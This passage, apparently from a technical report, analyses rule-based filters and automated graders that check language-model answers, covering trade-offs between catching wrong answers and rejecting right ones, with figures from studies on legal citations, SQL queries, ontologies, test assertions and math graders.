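Applying the same test to the answers that pass gives an upper limit on w. With the older model, 760 of the released answers are right and 100 are wrong, so the firm does better to release nothing if w is more than 7.6b. The filter is the best choice only when w is between 0.4b and 7.6b. With the newer model, that range is 4.9b to 93.1b.

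### One operating point or a curve

Machine learning researchers now study the same problem under the name *selective prediction*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that returns 1 to release the prediction or 0 to withhold it. Coverage and selective risk measure its performance. When every error counts equally, selective risk is the share of released predictions that are wrong, or one minus precision. Chow's error rate differs because it divides the number of errors by the number of all cases, including rejected ones.

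If the system has a confidence score, the developer can set the minimum score required to give an answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention in scientific reasoning, moves this threshold from 0 to 1 and records coverage and risk at each setting. The results form a risk–coverage curve, and a developer can choose a point on it based on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a withheld one.

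*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports results for 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it needed to answer a question, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if its average confidence reached a threshold. In the baseline, the same models reasoned step by step and answered every question. All figures are averages over the models, and yield is coverage minus the share of questions answered wrongly.

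| | Baseline | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.9% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Coverage | 100% | 94.5% | 87.6% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 13.1% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Yield | 86.9% | 83.6% | 78.7% |

Moving from the baseline to a threshold of 0.50 loses about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one removed, and moving from 0.50 to 0.90 loses about 2.5. This fits Chow's finding that, under the best possible rule, the first rejections remove the most errors and each further reduction in errors takes more rejections. The confidence scores were bunched together, so the results at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 are almost identical, and the five thresholds offer fewer than five distinct trade-offs.

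A yes-or-no rule has no threshold to adjust, so the firm can only use it or not. This gives one operating point besides that of the unfiltered model. Chow analysed a similar case, in which two classes of pattern look identical over part of their range. A machine that always guesses makes an error on one pattern in eight. Rejecting every ambiguous pattern removes all the errors but rejects three patterns in eight, two of which the machine would have got right. The machine is equally likely to be wrong on every ambiguous pattern, so no threshold can separate them, and only rejecting some of them at random can reach a point in between.

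Some rules contain a number that the firm can adjust, such as the 0.5 percent tolerance on sums. Reducing it to 0.1 percent would catch more misread digits but also reject more correct totals with unusual rounding. The firm could also withhold only answers that break at least two rules. Either approach gives several operating points, though far fewer than a continuous score would.

### How false rejections add up

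Suppose a filter has ten rules, and each independently rejects 2 percent of right answers. A right answer then passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 percent, so the filter rejects 18.3 percent of right answers.

Real rules overlap. For example, a rule against negative totals and a rule against negative tax both reject the same credit notes, so using both loses only slightly more right answers than using one. The total loss would stay at 2 percent if all ten rules rejected the same right answers, and would reach its maximum of 20 percent if no right answer broke more than one rule.

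Catches add up as well. If each rule independently catches 10 percent of wrong answers, all ten together catch 65 percent. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, precision rises to 95.5 percent but yield falls to 73.5 percent. The later rules contribute less and less:

| Out of 900 right and 100 wrong answers | First rule | Tenth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers it removes | 18 | 15 |
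| Wrong answers it removes | 10 | 3.9 |
| Break-even harm of a wrong answer | 1.8b | 3.9b |

The tenth rule tests only answers that have passed the other nine, and about 95 percent of those are right. Adding rules therefore raises the share of right answers reaching the next rule, just as improving the model would. Testing each rule alone will make the later ones look better than they are.

Aksu proves that enough independent checks can bring precision as close to 100 percent as desired if each check's c is greater than its f. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds. But Aksu assumes that the system generates a new answer after every rejection. In a single pass, each added rule that rejects any right answers reduces yield further.

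False rejections also accumulate when a program checks each step of a task. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) considers programs that solve logic puzzles by trying partial solutions and going back when one looks hopeless. The search can still succeed, though more slowly, if the checker wrongly approves a dead end, but it fails if the checker wrongly rejects a step on the only path to a solution. The acceptable false rejection rate therefore shrinks in proportion as the number of checks grows. Keeping 90 percent of right paths through ten independent checks requires each check to reject no more than about 1 percent of right steps. With 100 checks, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

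### Measuring the two rates

The firm needs answers it knows to be right to estimate f, and answers it knows to be wrong to estimate c. It can't estimate both from rejected answers alone, although those documents reach a clerk anyway. In the trial, the clerk would find that 40 of the 58 rejected answers were wrong, which gives block precision but doesn't show whether the filter caught 40 of 50 wrong answers or 40 of 500. Checking only released answers gives precision but doesn't show how many right answers the filter rejected.

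The firm therefore has to label answers from both groups. Suppose it labels all 58 rejected answers and a random 200 of the 942 released ones, and finds 13 errors among the 200. At that rate, about 61 of the released answers are wrong. The estimated catch rate is then 40 out of 101 wrong answers, or 40 percent, and the estimated false rejection rate is 18 out of 899 right answers, or 2 percent.

The catch rate estimate is less reliable than the false rejection rate estimate. With 13 errors in a sample of 200, the number of wrong answers released could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 102, which puts the catch rate between 28 and 53 percent. The false rejection rate stays close to 2 percent across that range. Catch rates become harder to measure as models improve, because 1,000 labelled answers from a model that is right 98 percent of the time include only about 20 wrong ones.

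One solution is to collect wrong answers deliberately. Zhou and colleagues tested their checkers on eight solutions per problem, four right and four wrong where possible. Such a balanced sample is good for estimating c and f, but precision and block precision calculated from it apply only to a model that is right half the time. The filter with c = 0.5 and f = 0.05 has a block precision of 91 percent on a balanced sample but only 17 percent on the newer model's answers. The firm should take c and f from the balanced sample and put them into the formulas with its own p.

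The sample also has to resemble the documents the filter will check in use. The false rejection rate of the rule against negative totals equals the share of credit notes among the right answers, so a test on ordinary invoices would give a rate of zero.

Even with a representative sample, finding no false rejections doesn't prove that there are none. If the true rate is 1 percent, the filter has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 right answers in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The same reasoning gives the *rule of three*. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3 ÷ n. The rule is accurate when n is more than about 30. It also applies to errors among released answers, so if 300 released answers contain no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that precision is at least 99 percent.

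For a very accurate model, a test on 300 right answers with no rejections may not be enough, because the false rejection rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, the filter would remove about 10 of the newer model's right answers per 1,000, as many as the wrong ones it catches. With ten rules, the firm should run all of them on the same 300 right answers. If no rule rejects any of them, the 1 percent limit applies to the whole filter. If the firm instead tests each rule on a different set of 300, each rule could still reject up to 1 percent of right answers, and all ten together could reject almost 10 percent.

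## How well have filters done in measured tests?

Most tests of filters report how much precision rose, but not how many right answers the filter rejected. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 give both rates, or enough counts to calculate them.

### Looking for citations in the source

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek V3 to split Italian tax-court judgments into the legal questions the judge decided. For each question, the model listed the laws, earlier cases, official guidance and legal principles the judge relied on. Models sometimes invent citations, so a filter searched the judgment for each citation and deleted those it could not find.

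The filter tries three searches and keeps a citation if any succeeds. It first looks for the same text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. It then uses Linkoln, a program that converts Italian legal citations into standard identifiers, to match different ways of writing the same law. Finally, it looks for the citation's number with the right year within 100 characters of it. Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. To pass, a principle must appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 recognised principles that two tax-law experts drew up.

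The filter is rule-based because its checks don't use a language model. But a language model, DeepSeek V3, labels each citation as a law, a case, guidance or a principle, and that label determines which test the filter applies.

The experts tested the filter on 264 citations that the model had extracted from 50 judgments. They found 31 hallucinated citations, which were either missing from the judgment or presented as principles when they were not. The filter removed 29 of these 31, a catch rate of 93.5 percent, and 7 of the 233 valid citations, a false rejection rate of 3.0 percent. Precision, the share of citations that were valid, rose from 88.3 to 99.1 percent. Yield, the share of the original 264 that were valid and kept, fell from 88.3 to 85.6 percent.

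The catch rate depends heavily on the list of principles. Principles made up only 29 of the 264 citations but 20 of the 31 hallucinations, and the filter caught all 20. Twelve of these appeared in the judgment, so a text search alone would have passed them. The experts compiled the list without using the 50 test judgments, but they also decided what counted as a principle when they graded the citations, which favours the filter. Among the other citations, the filter caught 9 of 11 hallucinations. The two it missed were invented cases that named the wrong court, but their number and year happened to occur together in the judgment. With only 31 hallucinations in the sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 79 and 98 percent.

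Here, "valid" means only that the citation appears in the judgment. The experts considered about 73 percent of the citations that passed the filter to be relevant to the legal question the model had attached them to. Nearly all the rest were real citations attached to the wrong question, an error that searching the judgment can't detect.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested a similar check on academic references. A model with web search looked up 75 references from each of the check's three classes. It found that all 75 confirmed matches, 71 of the 75 probable matches, and 8 of the 75 references classed as hallucinated were real. Block precision was therefore at most 89 percent. The samples were the same size regardless of how many references each class contained, so they don't give a catch rate or a false rejection rate on their own.

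### Checking database queries

Database queries are harder to check than citations, because a wrong query may still run. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) introduces QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions by having a small language model write SQL queries. Before a query runs, code checks that its tables and columns exist and that it combines tables only in permitted ways. After it runs, code checks that the query covered the right period and applied the conditions in the company's definition of the figure, and that the result is neither empty nor impossible.

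Lee ran the checks on 140 reference queries known to be correct, and all passed. By the rule of three, the false rejection rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. It could be higher on the model's own queries, because a model may write a correct query in a way the rules don't expect. Lee had also used reference queries like these to repair the rules. An earlier version rejected correct queries because one rule treated the lack of a direct link between two tables as a ban on using both in the same query. The software's test suite now requires every reference query to pass.

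The checks also let many wrong answers through. In development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong, and in validation, 8 of 24 were. Lee calls this share the "false-clean rate". Precision, the share of passing answers that were right, was 83.7 percent in development and 66.7 percent in validation. The catch rate is unknown because Lee does not report how many wrong answers the checks rejected.

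Lee then tested the whole agent on 80 new questions. It answered 37 and got 24 right, for a precision of 64.9 percent. All 13 wrong answers were to questions that were ambiguous or that the database lacked the information to answer. The agent should have declined those questions or asked what the user meant. It also failed to answer 16 of the 40 answerable questions. These losses can't be attributed to the checks alone, because the agent also uses rules to decide whether to attempt a question and withholds answers when its confidence score is low.

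*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) directly measured the rates of errors removed and right answers lost on questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins. The rules come from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a database and how they relate. For example, if an ontology states that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person, a query that looks up Dublin's birth date to find out when it was founded breaks the rules. But a query that wrongly answers "Who founded Dublin?" with a list of people born there passes, because people can be born in cities.

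Seven models answered 210 questions three times each, and 3,383 of the answers contained a query that the rules could check. The researchers also added faults to correct queries.

| Source of the rules | Catch rate, real answers | False rejection rate, real answers | Catch rate, artificial faults | False rejection rate, unaltered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology published with UniProt | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
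| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| No ontology; reject only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |

On real answers, the published ontology rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones. If 75 percent of answers were right before filtering, it would raise precision to only 75.5 percent and remove 126 right answers per 1,000. The ontology derived from the data would raise precision to 75.9 percent and remove 26. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote three ontologies from a summary of the data. One caught 43.4 percent of wrong answers but rejected 24.3 percent of right ones, and the other two each caught less than 9 percent of wrong answers.

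All the rules looked far better on artificial faults, because most altered queries return nothing, whereas wrong answers from the models almost always contained plausible results. Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that the rules had missed and agreed on the cause of 41. In 34 of those, the query followed the wrong relationship through the database or had the wrong conditions or scope.

Rules can work well on a database when they test a condition stated in the question. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) filters candidate answers from Hetionet, a database of biomedical facts. On a question that excluded answers with a certain property, a rule that enforced this exclusion raised precision from 17 to 62 percent without losing any right answers, which implies that it removed about 87 percent of the wrong ones. On a question without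 an exclusion, rules about the type of answer raised precision by only 4 points. The test favoured the filter, because the reference answers came from the same database as the rules. But with 10 percent of the relevant facts deleted, the filter still kept every right answer it received, because it treated a missing fact as unknown rather than false.

### When a model writes the rules

Experts or developers wrote most of the rules in these evaluations. DeCon, a system for checking software tests, has a language model write the rules. Each software test contains an assertion, which states what a function should return for a given input, for example that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. If the assertion is wrong, the test reports a fault in a correct program.

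Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeCon*, had four models write assertions for the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. The filter works in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 reads the description of a function and writes postconditions for it, such as that the result must be either "YES" or "NO".
2. Code tests these postconditions on the examples in the description, about three per problem, and discards any postcondition that a correct example breaks.
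3. Code applies the remaining postconditions to the assertions and rejects any assertion that breaks one.

Once the rules exist, no model takes part in checking an assertion, so these are post-condition checks even though a model wrote them.

Yu and colleagues report that precision, the share of passing assertions that were right, rose by between 31.8 and 146.7 percent in relative terms. The smallest gain was from 58.4 to 77.0 percent, for assertions by GPT-3.5. The largest was from 19.5 to 48.1 percent, for assertions by an older model called InCoder, so more than half of the assertions that passed were still wrong. The filter rejected at most 11.3 percent of right assertions in every case (a recall of at least 88.7 percent). It rejected about 70 percent of wrong assertions with GPT-3.5's rules and 72 percent with GPT-4's. Yu and colleagues say in the abstract that DeCon detects more than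 64 percent of incorrect assertions, but that figure is the average precision after filtering.

The researchers repeated the test without the second step to find out how much that step matters. The figures below combine the results for all 175,180 distinct assertions, of which 36.0 percent were right before filtering.

| Rules | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
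| GPT-3.5's, tested on examples | 70.2% | 9.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3.5's, untested | 98.2% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4's, tested on examples | 71.7% | 6.2% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4's, untested | 88.9% | 37.0% | 76.1% |

GPT-3.5's untested rules rejected four out of five right assertions. They caught 31,431 more wrong assertions than the tested rules but lost 44,416 more right ones. Precision was still higher without the second step, so a developer who looked only at precision would keep the untested rules. About 40 percent of GPT-3.5's postconditions were wrong, and the examples exposed 80 percent of those.

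Losing a correct assertion matters less than losing a correct invoice total, because several assertions usually test the same function. Yu and colleagues measured this using versions of the problems with deliberate faults. The correct assertions left after filtering with GPT-4's tested rules found faults in 99.3 percent of the problems where the full set had found them. With GPT-3.5's untested rules, the figure was 22.5 percent.

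The four models that wrote the assertions are now old, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes. At the removal rates measured for GPT-4's tested rules, the filter would remove more right assertions than wrong ones for any model that was right more than 92 percent of the time.

### Approving only what the rules can prove

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks approve an answer only if it follows logically from a written policy, such as an airline's refund terms, whereas the filters above release any answer that doesn't break a rule. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which an expert can review. When a chatbot answers a question, three models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, ordinary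 code for deciding logical problems, then determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules. In the strictest setting, all three translations must support the same claim.

The solver can catch errors that are hard to see. In one example, a chatbot tells a pensioner that $35.40 is not enough for a low-season ticket to a park. The park sells credits at a discount, and the solver found a combination of credits and cash that brings the price to $35.34. Two Claude models that judged the chatbot's answer both accepted it. But as with RvLLM, models do the translation, so this is not strictly a post-condition check.

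Bayless and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.2 percent in the strictest setting. They define soundness as one minus the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, which was 13 of 1,566 in this test. A filter that rejected every answer would score 100 percent, so soundness doesn't measure how useful a filter is.

The filter rejected 884 of the 1,047 right answers, a false rejection rate of 84.4 percent. It caught 506 of the 519 wrong ones, or 97.5 percent, and precision rose from 66.9 to 92.6 percent. Yield, the share of all results that were right and passed the filter, fell to 10.4 percent. The 1,566 results are not all independent cases, because they total exactly three times the dataset's 522 examples.

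Using three translations instead of one accounts for much of the loss. With a single translation, the filter approved 332 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Requiring three to agree removed 9 of those wrong answers but also 169 right ones. Precision fell slightly, from 93.8 to 92.6 percent. Soundness rose from 98.6 to 99.2 percent because there were fewer wrong approvals, and the measure doesn't count the right answers lost.

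Human review of the logical rules helped more. In translating Ryanair's refund policy, the model had included the general rule that passengers who don't travel get no refund, but had not connected it to later exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. After reviewers spent several hours working on such problems, the false rejection rate fell from 75.0 to 54.5 percent, and the filter approved none of the wrong answers, down from 2 of 18. Eighteen wrong answers are too few to show that the filter no longer approves any, and the reviewers had already used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

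### Rejecting a whole answer for one failed quotation

A rule that correctly finds a fault can still reject right answers if it discards more than the faulty part. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, had four models extract information from the "Risk Factors" sections of US companies' annual reports. Each model returned three lists: risks, economic shocks that had already affected the company, and shocks the company expected. Every item needed a quotation from the report. If one quotation didn't match the source closely enough, the code rejected all three lists.

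This rule rejected between 1.6 and 11.9 percent of 12,398 sections, depending on the model, even though the program could retry up to 14 times after a failure. Research that needed results from all four models lost more, because the models failed on different sections and only 77.6 percent of sections passed for all four. When Gun checked the list of past and current shocks separately, 98.6 percent passed.

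To see whether the stricter rule had at least removed errors, Gun had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 150 shocks from rejected answers and 150 from accepted ones, without telling it which were which. By its strict standard, 28.2 percent of the rejected shocks were valid, compared with 31.9 percent of the accepted ones. Block precision, the share of rejected shocks that were invalid, was therefore about 72 percent, but rejecting shocks at random would have given almost the same figure. The rule rejected invalid shocks only about 1.2 times as often as valid ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A second model, from OpenAI, also found no clear difference between rejected and accepted shocks. Gun did not compare either model's judgements with those of people, and samples of 150 could miss a modest benefit.

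The rule also rejected answers unevenly across years. Among sections with substantial text, the answers from all four models passed for 85 percent of sections from 2025 but only 48 percent of sections from 2000. A researcher who counted the rejected answers as showing no shocks would have found an increase in shocks over time that came partly from the filter.

### Why the rates differ

The table summarizes the main results. Catch rates and false rejection rates are only roughly comparable across studies, because the studies define a wrong answer differently.

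| Study and filter | Sample | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Precision before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccioli and colleagues: search for legal citations | 264 citations | 93.5% | 3.0% | 88.3% → 99.1% |
| Yu and colleagues: GPT-4's rules, tested on examples | 175,180 assertions | 71.7% | 6.2% | 36.0% → 65.1% |
| Bayless and colleagues: logical proof, three translations | 1,566 results | 97.5% | 84.4% | 66.9% → 92.6% |
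| Orzechowski and colleagues: published ontology | 3,383 real answers | 18.9% | 16.8% | Not reported |
| Orzechowski and colleagues: ontology derived from data | 3,383 real answers | 8.2% | 3.5% | Not reported |
| Lee: checks on SQL queries | 140 correct queries; 110 answers that passed | Not reported | 0% | Unknown → 83.7% (development), 66.7% (validation) |
| Gun: all-or-nothing quotation rule | 12,398 sections per model | Similar to false rejection rate | 1.6–11.9% of all answers, right or wrong | Little or no change |

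The legal filter does well mainly because its rule closely matches the study's definition of a wrong answer. The study counts a citation as hallucinated if the judgment doesn't contain it, and the filter tests for that. If irrelevant citations had also counted as wrong, the catch rate would have been only about a third. The ontology rules test whether the parts of a query fit together, but in most of the models' wrong queries the parts did fit together and the query didn't match the question.

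Filters also differ in how they treat answers they can't check. Amazon's filter rejects any answer that it can't translate consistently or prove, which gives it the highest catch rate and the highest false rejection rate in the table. Orzechowski and colleagues let an answer pass if the evidence needed to check it was missing, so their rules missed more errors but rejected fewer right answers than they otherwise would have.

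Testing the rules on known right answers lowers the false rejection rate. Three examples per problem cut it from 80.0 to 9.5 percent for GPT-3.5's rules, and Lee's reference queries exposed the faulty rule about combining tables. Orzechowski and colleagues deliberately used the published UniProt ontology without correcting it where it disagreed with the data.

Some of the catch rates were measured on errors that researchers made on purpose. Bayless and colleagues created most of their wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by negating a claim or removing a condition. Such rates can be misleading. In the UniProt results, the published ontology caught 60.1 percent of artificial faults but only 18.9 percent of real errors. Amazon's filter might also catch a smaller share of the mistakes a chatbot makes on its own.

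DeCon raised precision by 29 points and the legal filter raised it by only 11, although the legal filter had a higher catch rate and a lower false rejection rate. DeCon gained more because it started with mostly wrong answers. If each filter kept its two rates but received the other's mix of right and wrong answers, the legal filter would raise precision from 36.0 to 89.4 percent, and DeCon would raise it from 88.3 to 96.1 percent.

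## Why do rules reject right answers?

In the measured tests, filters rejected between 0 and 84 percent of right answers. A right answer can fail because the rule doesn't recognise its form, the code misreads it, a list the rule relies on is incomplete, the answer is an exception to the rule, or the code rejects any answer it can't check.

The best measurements come from mathematics, where researchers have tested rule-based graders on hundreds of thousands of answers. These graders compare each answer with a reference answer, which a post-condition check doesn't have, so we can't use their error rates to estimate those of a filter on invoices. The graders' error rates are evidence only of how often code fails to recognise a right answer because of how the model wrote it or how the code read it.

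### How often graders reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections. They ran three popular graders on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o decided which answers were right, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. For every grader and collection, at least 98.8 percent of the answers that passed were right. The study also reports recall, the share of right answers accepted. Subtracting recall from one gives the false rejection rate:

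| Grader | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly compares text) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math (parses notation) | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face (parses notation) | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

In mathematics, the graders did worst on Skywork-OR1, a collection of hard problems, where they rejected 22 percent of right answers (a recall of 0.78). They did far worse on general science, where answers take more varied forms.

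In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and checked them with another grader, Prime Verifier. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5 percent, were right, and a manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found only one mistake. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. Block precision was therefore at most 61.5 percent. The false rejection rate was lower than 38.5 percent. It was about 10 percent if nearly all of the other 774,000 or so answers were right and in the required format, and higher if many were not.

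*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a similar result. On MATH-500, a standard set of problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

### An equivalent form

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is π/4 and the model answers 45°. These are the same angle, but the grader rejects the answer. In another, the reference answer is C(n, 4) and the model writes the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

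Xu and colleagues found that ordinary language in the answer or the reference was the most common cause of false rejections. For example, a model answered "odd" when the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting were the next most common cause, followed by differences in notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5).

Whether some of these rejections are wrong depends on how strict the grader should be. Xu and colleagues' examples of wrongly rejected answers include 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3 percent for 1.27 percent. A mathematics teacher might accept both, but a firm that rounded a tax rate this way would pay the wrong amount.

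In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was certainly a mistake. Four grader configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Gupta and Joshi cite this range as evidence that many errors come from how a grader is configured. Two of the four configurations were different settings of the same program, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites.

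Many of the failures had trivial causes. Both Math-Verify settings accepted the fraction ½ but rejected it when it was followed by a full stop. At its default setting, Math-Verify rejected 37 percent of rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation, and about 3 percent of other rewrites. These aren't false rejection rates for real answers, because models don't produce every variant equally often. But they show that a developer can lose many right answers to differences that are easy to fix.

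### Faulty extraction

Before a grader can compare an answer, it has to find the answer in the model's text and convert it to a form that code can use. Both steps can damage a right answer. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one grader's parser dropped the exponent from a², leaving a. Parsing could also alter the reference answer so that a right answer no longer matched. They fixed this by putting the reference inside the same markup that the model uses for its final answer.

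*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a script that looks for a fixed phrase in the answer and takes the last number after it. The script treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros after the point. In German, a full stop separates thousands, so the script would turn 12.000, meaning twelve thousand, into 12. The firm's code would make the same kind of mistake if it read a total of "71.522" on a German invoice as a little over 71 euros.

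Extra words can have the same effect. When Xin put "The answer is" before right answers, three of the configurations rejected between 51 and 72 percent of them. Xin doesn't count these as defects, because not every grader is meant to extract an answer from a sentence. But a developer who doesn't know what a grader expects will still lose right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. According to *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted to its public ranking because the original mathematics grading was faulty.

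### An incomplete database

A lookup rule rejects a new supplier's correct tax number if the database doesn't list it yet. A grader can likewise reject a right answer if its reference lists only some of the right answers. Gupta and Joshi report on a study that collected model answers a grader had marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training data. On inspection, 16.4 percent of them were right. The grader had rejected these either because the reference was incomplete or because the grader didn't recognise an equivalent form. The figure combines both causes, so it doesn't show how many right answers were rejected because of incomplete references alone.

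### A rule that is only usually true

The code may read an answer correctly and still reject it because the rule has an exception, as with the negative total on a credit note. He et al. describe a case in programming, where their test software runs a program and compares its output with a stored output. The software can't handle tasks where the same input has several valid outputs. For example, if two routes between two towns are equally short and only one is stored, the software would reject a program that returned the other.

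A better rule tests what makes an output valid. Code can check that a route connects the two towns and is as short as the stored one, without requiring the same roads. This is closer to Hoare's idea of a post-condition.

### Rejection by default

Many checking programs fail an answer when they can't determine whether it is correct. The test software from He et al. returns "False" if a program uses more than 50 gigabytes of memory, as it does for a wrong output. An earlier version could crash when it ran many tests at once, which produced incorrect results.

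One grader in Xin's test tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, and then SymPy, an algebra program. It returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the rewrites, mostly because it couldn't parse them, and accepted all the rest. If a developer treats "no verdict" as "wrong", this grader rejects about one in eight right rewrites. Amazon's filter does this by default, which helps explain its high false rejection rate.

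### Whose right answers go missing

An average false rejection rate can hide large differences between questions. Suppose nine in ten of the firm's invoices are domestic, and the filter rejects 1 percent of right answers on those but 41 percent on foreign ones. The average is 5 percent, which looks acceptable despite the heavy losses on foreign invoices.

Rules are especially likely to reject right answers to hard questions, because those answers tend to be complicated. A formula or a set of intervals can be written in more ways than a whole number, so a parser has more chances to misread it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports extraction failures that fit this pattern. With Llama-3 70B, the extraction code failed to find an answer in 0.0 percent of replies on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and in 7.4 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Some of those replies were probably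 wrong anyway, so these figures don't measure how many right answers were lost.

The false rejection rate can therefore rise as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face grader accepted an average of only 92 percent of right answers from two reasoning models, and a larger share from weaker models. They explain that the stronger models solve complex problems that weaker ones get wrong, and the grader often rejects right answers to those problems. The earlier comparison of one filter on two models used an f of 5 percent for both. If f is higher for the better model, the filter loses even more right answers than that comparison showed.

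Faulty grading can also make a question look harder than it is. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier rejected all eight of the model's answers on half of the questions. Language models that checked the same answers rejected all eight on only 35 percent of the questions.

Zhou and colleagues found that LLM checkers without a reference answer also accept fewer right answers on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker rejected 49.0 percent of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest. The cause is partly different from that for rules, because an LLM checker often works out its own answer, gets it wrong and then rejects the right one.

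In a second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin generated eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and found that grading errors clustered by problem. The correlation between errors on answers to the same problem was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the grader got either all eight wrong or none. The clustering was strong for roots and intervals and close to zero for units. Xin notes that shared difficulty may explain part of it. A more basic doubt is that Xin calculated the correlation from the graders' verdicts, without human labels, so it may partly reflect the model getting the same problem wrong eight times.

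To find such losses, the firm has to measure f separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as foreign invoices, credit notes and new suppliers. This requires more labelled answers than measuring the average. By the rule of three, if the filter rejects none of 30 right answers on foreign invoices, its false rejection rate for that group could still be as high as 10 percent.

### Normalising answers first

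The easiest fix is to convert answers to a standard form before checking them, for example by removing extra spaces and writing every number in the same way. Huang and colleagues' results suggest this works. On the same Skywork-OR1 answers, the grader that mainly compares text rejected 22 percent of right answers, while the two that parse notation rejected 12 and 14 percent. Precision was at least 98.8 percent for all three.

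Xin's second study compared graders with human judgements on 5,556 answers, a sample that deliberately included cases where the graders disagreed. An exact text comparison agreed with the human label on 75.9 percent of them. After normalising spaces and notation, agreement rose to 89.5 percent. The gain depended on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Exact text | Normalised text | Number parser |
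|---|---|---|---|
| Interval or list of coordinates | 63.5% | 96.0% | Not applicable |
| Fraction | 72.0% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Number with a unit | 60.3% | 60.3% | 100% |
| Answer ending in a full stop | 83.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |

Normalising the text did not help with units. The number parser handled units perfectly but did worse than plain text comparison on answers ending in a full stop. A developer therefore has to test each conversion on the answer formats the model produces.

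Normalising can also let wrong answers through. The SymPy-based grader treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01 percent. In Xin's test, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the correct number was 10,000 or more. On the invoice for 71,522 euros, it would accept 71,523. A fixed tolerance of one cent would avoid this.

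No conversion helps when a supplier is missing from the database or the rule itself has an exception.

### Separating "fails" from "cannot be evaluated"

A check can return "no verdict" as well as pass or fail. The firm can then reject answers that break a rule and decide separately what to do with those the code couldn't judge. This would remove every false rejection by the SymPy-based grader in Xin's test of rewrites, because the grader accepted every rewrite it could judge. But all the rewrites were right answers, so this doesn't show that the grader is reliable. The grader also accepted 16 percent of the answers that were off by one.

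In Xin's second study, the number parser agreed with the human label on 98.2 percent of the answers it judged, but it judged only 30.9 percent of the sample. Xin also tried choosing a grader according to the type of answer, with a small language model as one of the options. This gave 97.1 percent agreement on 55.6 percent of the answers. However, Xin chose the graders using the same labels used to measure agreement, so the result looks better than it would on new answers.

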